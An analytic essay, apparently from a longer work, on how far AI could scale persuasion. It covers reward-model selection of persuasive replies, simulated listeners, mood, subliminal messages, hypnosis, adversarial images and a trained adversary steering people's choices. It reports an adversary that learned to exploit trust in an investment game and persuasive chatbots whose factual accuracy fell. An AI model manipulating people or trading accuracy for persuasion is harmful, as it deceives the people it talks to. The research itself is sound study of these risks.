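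The scorer would also have to recognise the exceptional draft. If such messages were one in a thousand, a scorer trained on 50,000 past messages would have seen about 50 of them and might have learned what they have in common. It would probably have seen none if they were one in a million, and would then have no particular reason to rank them highly. Heavy tails therefore help a persuader most when the rare successes are common enough to learn from, or when the scorer predicts people's reactions well enough to recognise a new kind of success.

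### A scorer trained on 56,283 conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-k selection on real people. Language models argued for positions on British political issues in text conversations with adults in the UK. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind.

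The reward model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their supplement that they cut each conversation off after one exchange, after two, and so on, and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. To keep it from fitting noise in the data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether the participant had marked the latest message as compelling, and how the participant would rate the conversation. In the new experiments, the persuading AI wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in a later experiment), and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

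Selection added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of the open models, which the researchers had trained only for general conversation. It raised the effect of the smallest, a version of Meta's Llama that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive past conversations, but this had no detectable benefit. Those conversations may have been persuasive partly because of who was listening, which a model can't copy.

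Selection helped much less with models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. It made no measurable difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in the next. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent answers, so the scorer chooses among candidates that differ less (a smaller spread in the formula).

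The formula gives only a rough estimate here because it was not designed for choices made turn by turn. For the open models, a gain of 2.32 points from 12 candidates implies that accuracy times spread was about 1.4 points. For the companies' models, a gain of 0.80 points from 20 candidates implies about 0.4 points. If those values held for much larger searches, a million candidates per turn would add about 7 points for the open models and 2 for the companies' models. Effects of that size would matter in a close election but are far too small to control anyone.

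These figures could be too low for two reasons. Each candidate followed the same instruction about how to argue, such as telling a story or giving facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a scorer choosing between different instructions would do better. A scorer with more training data might also be more accurate. But giving the AI information about the participant added only about 0.4 points on average, which suggests that people respond to messages in fairly similar ways. If so, there is a limit to how persuasive individual texts can be.

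### Why choosing the right facts can be hard

A persuader may have to choose among facts as well as among drafts. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, by Zachary Wojtowicz of Harvard, considers a speaker who knows many facts and can report any selection of them to a listener who reasons correctly about whatever she hears. Wojtowicz proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some selection would raise her belief in a claim to a given level. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds an answer in every case. A fast method for one such problem would work for all of them, including the search for mathematical proofs of a given length, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

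An example shows where the difficulty comes from. A journalist wants to convince her editor that a minister took a bribe. The editor can think of ten equally likely ways the minister was paid, and gives each a weight of 1. He can also think of six innocent explanations for the minister's new wealth, each with a weight of 10, and leaves a weight of 1 for an innocent explanation that nobody has thought of. His belief in the bribe starts at 10 ÷ 71, or 14%, and he will publish if it reaches 87.5%.

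Each of the journalist's ten facts excludes some of the six innocent explanations, but also a different one of the ten ways of paying the bribe. A bank record, for instance, might show that the money didn't come from an aunt, but also that it didn't arrive by transfer. If three facts together exclude all six explanations, seven versions of the bribe remain against a weight of 1, so his belief reaches 87.5% and he publishes. If she needs four facts, six versions remain, his belief reaches only 86%, and he doesn't publish. If even one innocent explanation survives, his belief stays below 48%. If she told him all ten facts, they would exclude every version of the bribe.

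She therefore has to choose no more than three facts that together exclude all six explanations. There are only 175 selections to try with ten facts, but more than 10^57 with 1,000 facts and a limit of 30. She also can't judge a fact by itself, because its value depends on which explanations the other chosen facts already exclude.

Wojtowicz first shows that a computer can quickly check a proposed selection of facts. It works out which possibilities are consistent with all the facts and how much of those possibilities' weight belongs to the claim. Wojtowicz then shows that finding a selection is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This part of the proof translates exact cover, a known NP-complete puzzle, into a persuasion problem. The task in exact cover is to choose sets from a list so that every element appears in exactly one chosen set.

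The printed version of this second half has a gap. The selected sets must not overlap, but the construction ensures only that no element belongs to all of them. It would wrongly accept the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, which have no element common to all three although every pair overlaps. The theorem is still true. The journalist's problem is a case of set cover, which asks whether a limited number of sets can include every element and is also NP-complete. Choosing the weights and the threshold as in the example turns any set-cover puzzle into a persuasion problem.

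Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why people accept stories from others even when all the facts are public. Finding a convincing selection of those facts can take a lot of work, but checking someone else's is easy. This difference may also explain why law and public relations employ so many skilled people, and it is a reason to think AI will make persuasive messages cheaper to produce.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it limits persuasion less than it might seem to. If the facts are independent, as in the earlier example of ten facts for a claim and ten against, the speaker can report every fact that favours the claim. In a similar example from Wojtowicz, someone who wants an average to look high can report only the high measurements. A persuader can also settle for a selection that is good enough. If the editor would publish at 80%, the journalist could use up to six facts and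 would have a much easier search. Finding the shortest delivery route is an equally hard problem, and delivery companies manage with routes that are slightly longer.

In the hardest cases, a faster computer helps only modestly. Each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections, so a persuader who tries them all needs about a thousand times the computing power to handle ten more facts. A superintelligence might find better shortcuts than people do, but most computer scientists believe that no shortcut works quickly in every case.

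### What feedback costs

Checking is quick in the theorem because the speaker knows exactly how the listener will respond to any set of facts. With real people, checking is often the expensive part. Suppose that a persuader wants to know whether one message moves people 1 point further than another, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, needs about 6,300 people per message. The number comes from:

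people per message ≈ 15.7 × (variation in answers ÷ difference to detect)²

The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference being measured, so detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting a one-point difference. Researchers can reduce the variation in answers by asking for people's views beforehand and adjusting for them. In one comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, the adjusted answers still varied by about 15 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,500 people per group. To measure the 0.80-point gain from their reward model, they used about 9,200 people with the model selecting messages and 9,200 without it. Testing a thousand messages against each other with this precision would take millions of participants.

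A persuader who only wants to pick a good message needs far fewer people. If 100 people read each message, each average will be off by about 2 points by chance (20 ÷ √100). If the messages' true effects also have a spread of 2 points, the test results have a correlation of 0.71 with those effects, which is better than the scorer of accuracy 0.5 in the table. Testing 12 messages on 1,200 people then gives an expected gain of 2.3 points, by the formula for the best of many drafts. The test would give only weak evidence that the winner was really the best, but a campaign can use the message without proving that.

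Testing more messages helps only if the number of people grows too. Dividing the same 1,200 people among 120 messages leaves ten people per message, and the expected gain falls to about 1.5 points because luck determines most of the ranking. Testing a thousand messages on 100 people each would yield an expected gain of 4.6 points but require 100,000 people. The owner of a popular chatbot could reach that many far more easily than a researcher who pays participants.

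A chatbot's owner would instead have trouble knowing when persuasion has happened. Some users say an answer has convinced them only to be polite or to end the conversation, and many who do change their minds don't mention it. A fair comparison of messages would also need random assignment. The owner could randomise the messages and ask users for their opinions some time later. This would cost more than ordinary use of the chatbot but would not otherwise be expensive, and the results would improve with every conversation.

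Even unlimited money can't buy this kind of feedback on a message to one particular person. A fraudster can't test 100 versions of a request on the same bank clerk, because she would remember the earlier ones and soon become suspicious. He can practise on other clerks, but that teaches him how clerks respond in general. To find the most persuasive message for this clerk, he needs to test versions on something that responds as she would.

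### Simulated listeners

A sufficiently good simulation of a person would remove most of the effort of searching for persuasive messages. A persuader could test a million messages on it overnight without making a real listener suspicious. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built is a rough version of such a simulation, since it had to predict both what participants would say next and whether they would change their minds. It was good enough to improve the choice of replies, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate it was. For the open models, the reward model's accuracy multiplied by the spread in persuasiveness among candidate replies came to about 1.4 points. That result could mean that the reward model was fairly accurate but the replies were similarly persuasive, or that it was inaccurate but the replies varied widely.

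Simulating a specific individual is likely to be harder. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested scorers on a related task, in which a language model writes 64 versions of a text and the scorer picks the one closest to a reference text for a particular user. Four general-purpose reward models did poorly. On headlines, letting them choose from 64 versions made almost no difference, and on two other kinds of text, one model's choices were worse than simply taking the first version. Even where the models helped, the best achieved at most 23% of the improvement that a perfect selector would. A ranking model built for personalised text beat all four on all nine datasets. The task measured overlap between texts, and persuasion may be easier or harder to predict, but the result suggests that a model of people in general is a poor substitute for a model of one person.

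A language model can also play the listener, as in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. This gives a persuader nearly unlimited practice at almost no cost. The risk is that the persuader gets good at persuading language models rather than people. For example, a model playing a sceptical voter may be convinced by a well-organised list of arguments that a real voter would stop reading halfway through.

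Errors of this sort become a bigger problem as the search grows. Suppose a simulated listener mistakenly gives one message in 10,000 an extremely high score. A persuader choosing among 12 drafts will almost never encounter such a message, but one choosing among 100,000 will almost certainly encounter several and send one of them, because nothing else scores as high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that having more candidates makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, such errors dominate beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates, after which results stop improving or get worse.

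The point at which a larger search starts to make results worse depends on the scorer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 study of AI-written summaries, used different scorers to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, gave worse results than reward models trained on human judgments, and its results deteriorated much sooner as the number of candidates grew. A better simulation of people would therefore make each choice more accurate and allow a much larger search before its errors made the results worse.

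A persuader can use simulated listeners to narrow down the drafts before testing them on real people. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts whose effects have a spread of 2 points, and the simulation has an accuracy of 0.5. If the simulation picks the 12 drafts it rates highest and the persuader tests those on 1,200 real people, the expected gain is about 4.4 points. Testing all 1,000 drafts on real people would give 4.6 points but require 100,000 people, so a mediocre simulation could reduce the number of participants by nearly 99%. If its accuracy were only 0.1, the gain would be about 2.8 points, not much more than the 2.3 points from testing 12 random drafts.

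This combination suits a campaign aimed at the public, which can always test messages on another 1,200 people. The fraudster targeting one clerk has to send the message the simulation chose without a second test, so any errors in his model of her go uncorrected.

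## Mood, suggestion and inputs that bypass argument

The clerk also changes from day to day, so a fraudster's model of her may predict her well on a quiet morning but badly when she has slept for four hours and has a queue to clear. If some states make people easier to persuade, a persuader who can recognise or produce them might gain more from timing than from better arguments. Some people suspect that certain influences work without any argument, such as hidden messages, hypnosis, or a sight or sound that acts directly on the brain.

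### Careful weighing and quick cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is the best-known account of how a listener's state changes what persuades her. People who are willing and able to elaborate a message, meaning to think it through, weigh its arguments. People who are tired, distracted or indifferent rely more on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. Most listeners both weigh arguments and rely on cues.

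In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal to make everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students thought it would start the next year and affect them, and others thought it would start in ten years. They heard either strong or weak arguments, attributed either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. Students who expected to face the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the others mainly to the source.

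Another classic result from the same programme has been harder to replicate. It was that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments than people who don't. In 2016 a project called Many Labs 3 repeated the test at about twenty sites and did not find this difference, although strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones overall. Petty and two colleagues later obtained the predicted result with revised materials. The model is also hard to refute, because it allows a single factor such as mood to serve as a cue, to colour the listener's thoughts, or to change how much she thinks.

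A distracted listener may overlook the flaws in a bad argument, so the limits on persuading careful reasoners no longer apply to her. But she also overlooks the merits of a good argument, and under the model, opinions based on cues should fade sooner and affect behaviour less than those based on arguments. An AI whose main advantage was a large supply of relevant facts would therefore do better with an attentive listener.

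### Mood as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people judge many things by asking themselves how they feel about them, and sometimes mistake a mood they were already in for a reaction to the question. In their 1983 study, people they phoned on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people they phoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, presumably because people then had another explanation for their mood.

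The theory also suggests that a good mood signals safety and so makes people less careful. Bless and colleagues reported in 1990 that strong arguments persuaded sad students much better than weak ones did, while happy students responded about equally to both. A persuader with a weak case could therefore try to cheer people up first.

Neither finding reliably supports such a strategy. Lucas and Lawless (2013) studied more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested mood's effect on these judgments nine times and found much weaker, less consistent results than the early studies had. Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995) found that happy people examined arguments closely when they expected the message to keep them happy. This suggests that no single mood makes people credulous regardless of the message's subject.

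A study of judges shows how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of a passing state such as hunger. Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that approvals recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, often came last before a break. Hunger may have had some effect, but the data can't show that it was nearly that large.

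The evidence is better for emotions that the message itself produces. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 248 samples and about 27,000 people. It found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which is about 6 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Not all of this effect is due to emotion, since a frightening message about smoking usually also contains information about smoking.

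Timing could still give a modest advantage to an AI that talks to someone every day, though not to a stranger with a single chance to talk to them. Suppose the person's receptiveness varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. An AI that could identify the best of 30 days would gain about 2 points over one that picked a day at random, by the same formula as for choosing among drafts. If its guesses about the person's mood had an accuracy of 0.5, it would gain about 1 point.

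### Messages below awareness

A subliminal message is one that people's senses register without their noticing it, such as a word flashed on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. The idea became famous in 1957, when market researcher James Vicary claimed that hidden messages in a New Jersey cinema had greatly increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted that he had too little data for the results to mean anything.

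Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave volunteers commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, but switched the labels on half of the tapes. After a month of listening, neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. Many volunteers still believed they had improved in whatever the label promised, so the label had influenced their beliefs more than the hidden message had.

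Laboratory studies of subliminal messages do find some real effects. Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis of subliminal advertising and consumer choice found an average correlation of about 0.06. If half of all participants chose the product, that would mean roughly 53% of those who got the hidden message chose it, compared with 47% of those who did not. In a 2006 experiment by Karremans and colleagues, flashing the name of a drink made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. The message seems to have affected which drink they wanted without making them want a drink.

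Most subliminal effects disappear quickly. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found that a hidden word affected how people classified the next word only if the next word followed within about a tenth of a second. Ruch and colleagues (2016), however, reported effects on decisions some twenty minutes later. A chatbot that communicates only in text cannot flash words at its users, and even if it could, readable text would probably persuade them better.

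### Hypnosis

Hypnosis has much stronger effects than subliminal messages, though only in some people. On standard tests, perhaps 10 to 15% of people respond to nearly all suggestions and a similar share respond to almost none. These differences are stable. When Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested former students after 25 years, the new scores correlated at 0.71 with the old ones. A persuader therefore can't count on making a resistant person suggestible by choosing the right moment.

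Pain relief provides some of the best evidence that hypnosis is more than play-acting. Thompson and colleagues (2019) combined 85 trials in which researchers caused pain in healthy volunteers, all of whom presumably wanted less of it. Hypnosis with direct suggestions of relief reduced pain by 42% in highly suggestible people and 29% in people of medium suggestibility, but the least suggestible benefited little.

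In 1965, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested whether hypnosis could make people do things they would strongly resist. They told hypnotised volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands and throw the acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everybody safe. Five of the six hypnotised volunteers obeyed, but so did all six people in a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotised, so the result is not good evidence of hypnotic control. Participants later said they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt.

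The experiment found no sign that hypnosis added to the authority of a scientist in a laboratory. It can't rule out that hypnosis sometimes overcomes a strong wish, because the groups were tiny and no ethical experiment can involve real harm. An AI that spoke to millions of people could look for the most suggestible tenth, which no stage hypnotist can do on that scale, but it would still depend on their willingness to go along with it.

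### Images that fool networks and people

The idea of an input that directly controls a person owes much to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make an artificial neural network make a mistake. For instance, a network may recognise a photograph of a bear, then call it a truck after tiny changes that most people would dismiss as noise.

A simplified network shows why tiny changes can matter so much. Suppose it computes a score for "truck" by multiplying each of 150,000 brightness values by a weight and adding up the results, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value by 0.008 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.008 where the weight is negative. Every change then increases the score, which rises by 12 in total (150,000 × 0.01 × 0.008). Changes of the same size in random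 directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers still use the network's internal settings to work out which direction to push each value.

Nobody can read off a brain's settings this way, but images that fool one network often fool others with different designs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore tried to fool people with images that fooled ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

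The altered pictures caused more errors than the originals, but any distortion might do that, so the researchers added the same distortions upside down as a control. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the adversarial version than with this control. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to a neural network. Their choices matched the alteration more often than chance would predict. People generally weren't fooled when they had unlimited time.

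*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes what appears to be a new analysis of the same 38 people, and reports that they made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control. The paper's later experiments were new and had no time limit. In three of them, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two slightly different versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so its real subject gave no reason to prefer either version. People still chose the same version as the networks about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

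Even changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 had an effect. In one experiment with changes that small, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network the attack wasn't designed for chose it 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. This is possible, but the effect appeared when people had no other basis for choosing. When they had to name what a picture showed, they made few errors even with the largest changes in these experiments.

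Researchers have also disagreed about how similarly people and neural networks see images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could reliably predict how a machine would label images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for which images and answers people were shown. It attributes most of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are less open to this objection because they changed the images only subtly and used stricter controls, which may be why the effects were so small.

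Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using networks trained to resist adversarial changes. They kept the total change to each image below a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of nine animal categories. When the researchers used a resistant network to design the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When they used it to target a particular new category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

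These changes were less subtle than they may sound. Spread evenly over the image, they would come to about 20 brightness levels out of 255, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues tested. The altered pictures often contained recognisable features of the new animal, so a person who answered "bird" may have been describing the picture fairly accurately. A skilled painter could also turn a dog into a bird with a few strokes, without controlling anyone's mind. The new finding is that a machine could work out such changes for almost any starting picture without any data from human viewers.

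### A machine that steers choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether an AI adversary could influence simple decisions, which are closer to deciding what to do than naming an animal is. They first trained a neural network to predict how people would choose, using records of people doing the task normally. They then trained the adversary on this simulated person and tested it on real volunteers.

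In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares and learned each time whether they had won a small reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when, and its goal was to make people prefer one particular square. The 157 volunteers chose that square 70% of the time. Once someone had settled on it, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them.

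In a second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare symbols appeared. It set the timing in advance, without access to each person's responses.

The third task was a ten-round investment game in which people could entrust money to the adversary. The money tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When the researchers rewarded it for earning as much as possible, it learned from practice alone to repay generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and return nothing in the last round. When they rewarded it for fairness instead, it produced more equal earnings.

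It is unclear how much the artificial intelligence contributed. In a later competition, which had 3,521 participants in all, researchers submitted their own ways of timing the rewards in the same two-square task. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, two doctoral students designed a simple rule by hand. It assigned rewards to the favoured square in a slowly changing pattern, because people seemed to enjoy thinking they had worked out the logic. People chose that square 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's result, while the students' best fixed schedule reached about 64%.

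The entrant says this rule beat every other entry and credits a psychological insight. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the competition's published report, concludes instead that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Either way, a score of about 70% from both a trained adversary and two students working from a hunch suggests that the task itself leaves a cleverer persuader little room to do better. Participants also have little reason to resist, since the two squares are equally good and a reward is worth about a cent.

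### From small effects to arbitrary control

Adversarial examples lend some credibility to the idea of arbitrary control, in which the right input could produce any action. They are real inputs that make a complicated system produce an output the attacker chose. The human brain is a complicated network too, but attacking a person is very different from attacking an artificial network.

An attacker targeting a neural network normally has either the network itself or a good substitute for it. Substitutes work for human vision partly because people and networks both learn the statistical patterns of natural images. No comparable substitute exists for one person's decisions about her family or job. Even in the simple task Dezfouli and colleagues studied, an adversary needed the right kind of substitute. Against a simulated human, the adversary trained on human data produced the intended choice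 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm.

Training an adversary on its human target would take far too long. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training theirs directly on people and called it unfeasible. The version for the two squares took between 100,000 and 900,000 training steps. If each step needed one human choice and each choice took three seconds, 500,000 steps would take a person 17 days without sleep. The person would also change during training, whereas researchers can reset a network to exactly the same state before every attempt.

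Language is also a narrow channel. The images that Gaziv and colleagues altered had 150,528 separate values, and the attack worked by adding up the effects of many small changes. A ten-word sentence has only ten words to change, and readers can easily see any change. Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second across a wide range of languages. At that rate, speech would take more than eight hours to convey as many bits as one of those images contains before compression. This limits chatbots that use only text or speech much more than systems that can show people video.

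The brain may also be chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow until they change what happens next, as they do in the weather. If an error in the AI's model of a person's brain doubled every second, measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would extend a good prediction by only ten seconds. This is a strong argument that an AI couldn't control her exact movements an hour from now, but a weaker argument that it couldn't get her to sign a contract. A persuader can correct course as it goes, and much human behaviour, such as drivers stopping at red lights, is predictable without any knowledge of neurons.

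A few inputs do bypass judgment. Flashing lights can cause seizures in the small minority of people with photosensitive epilepsy, and in 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers to hospital. Scientists have also triggered seizures in rats by shining light on neurons they had first made sensitive to it, which required surgery. But a seizure is a breakdown of the brain's normal activity, and it is probably much easier to cause than a purposeful action such as walking to a safe and opening it.

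The best counterargument is that people have barely begun to look for such inputs. A far better searcher might find ones that no human researcher would think of, so our failure to find them is weak evidence that they don't exist. Gaziv and colleagues show how such failures can mislead. Anyone who had tested only the changes generated by ordinary networks would have concluded that people were immune to changes of that size, but other changes of the same size did affect them.

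Bayes' rule shows when this reply holds. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the existence of words that could control a typical person. If past searches would have missed such words 95% of the time, their failure lowers the estimate only to about 4.8%. If past searches would have missed them just 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1%. The reply is right that failure is weak evidence against extremely rare and strange inputs. It is stronger evidence against common ones, because billions of people have talked to one another for thousands of years, and somebody would probably have found such a phrase by accident, just as people found the flashing lights.

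But the reply gives no reason to start at 5% rather than at one in a million. The starting estimate has to come from evidence that the brain can be controlled through the senses, and the existing experiments provide very little. They involve glimpses of animals and choices between identical squares, and the adversaries often failed even at these tasks. There would be good reason to raise the estimate if experiments showed large effects on decisions that people cared about, and if those effects grew as the models of those people improved. Several of these objections would not apply to an AI that could also scan a person's brain in detail, though the person would have to lie still in a scanner first.

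## What makes an AI conversation persuasive

An AI can change people's opinions on issues such as immigration or hospital funding with ordinary typed arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of how it does so, in which they built the reward model described earlier. They also randomly varied most other features of the AI, including its size, its instructions and what it knew about the person it was talking to, so the results can show how much most of these features add to its persuasiveness.

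The study consisted of three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. It counted 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the number of individuals was 42,357. Each person rated a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position chosen in advance. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and some changes to the persuader increased it much more than others.

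| Change to the persuader | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
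| Reward model choosing the replies of companies' models | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

The static messages had effects of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their figures for GPT-4o give 48%. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues had not found this advantage. Part of the advantage may come from the extra time rather than the dialogue, since most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. A fairer test of dialogue would compare the conversation with reading for the same nine minutes.

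### Size and training

If persuasiveness grew quickly with model size, the owners of the largest models would have a large advantage. The 1.59-point gain in the table comes from comparing 17 models whose computing power varied more than ten-thousandfold. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was slightly larger, at 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

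Among the companies' own models it was 0.32 points, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have made no difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used about 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o. Grok-3's effect was 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The two versions of GPT-4o are the best evidence that later training matters more than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in size, yet the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive on average. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether anyone at the company intended that effect.

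Even the steady trend among open models implies diminishing returns from size, because each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Doubling the 10.6-point effect of the leading models through size alone would take more than four million times as much computing power. Newer models also differ from their predecessors in training, so this isn't a forecast of how persuasive they will be.

Model size mattered less for static messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on ten American political issues, on 25,982 people. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the average effect was 5.77 points, about the same as for messages by human writers. The best-fitting curve suggests that models ten times larger than the largest tested would add less than one point.

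The larger models' advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Many small models fail to write such messages, while large ones nearly always succeed and have little room to improve. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar problem in another study, where the smallest model was worse at making its language more or less persuasive on request. Size still helped in conversations, perhaps because answering unexpected objections is harder than writing a short text.

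### Facts and other methods

Each model in the British experiments followed one of eight instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others had it tell stories, show that similar people agreed, or use techniques from debates in Parliament, and one let it choose among all the methods. Two more came from research on how to reach political opponents. In moral reframing, the persuader connects its position to the listener's moral values. In deep canvassing, which human campaigners use on doorsteps, it draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

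The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The next best beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, but this doesn't show that they fail when humans use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see an AI as less empathic. A chatbot that spends half a short conversation asking about someone's feelings also has less time to make its case.

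To find out whether facts explained the differences, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that raised the number of claims per conversation, called claim density, also tended to raise persuasion, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give information and fewer than ten otherwise. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the set-ups in the study, and for 75% among the companies' models.

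Adding 30 claims to a conversation would not necessarily add 9 points. The experiments randomised the instructions rather than the claims, and an instruction to give evidence probably also changes which facts the AI chooses and how directly it argues. Such differences seem to matter, because the reward model made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the average rate, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as a better choice of claims.

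Even so, the results fit the view that people update on what they hear but don't allow enough for a persuader's choice of facts, like the listener in the earlier example who hears only the ten favourable ones. They fit less well with the view that people ignore evidence against their side and respond only to appeals to identity or emotion.

### The loss of accuracy

An AI with web search also rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. But the most persuasive set-ups were often the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, the share for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment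 and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o also had a share of accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the models themselves. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. Training these models to imitate successful conversations raised that share by about 5 points but did not make them detectably more persuasive.

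There is little evidence that the false claims did the persuading. Among set-ups with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, which produced no detectable gain in persuasion, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation for the false claims is that an AI that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of facts it can recall accurately and starts to guess.

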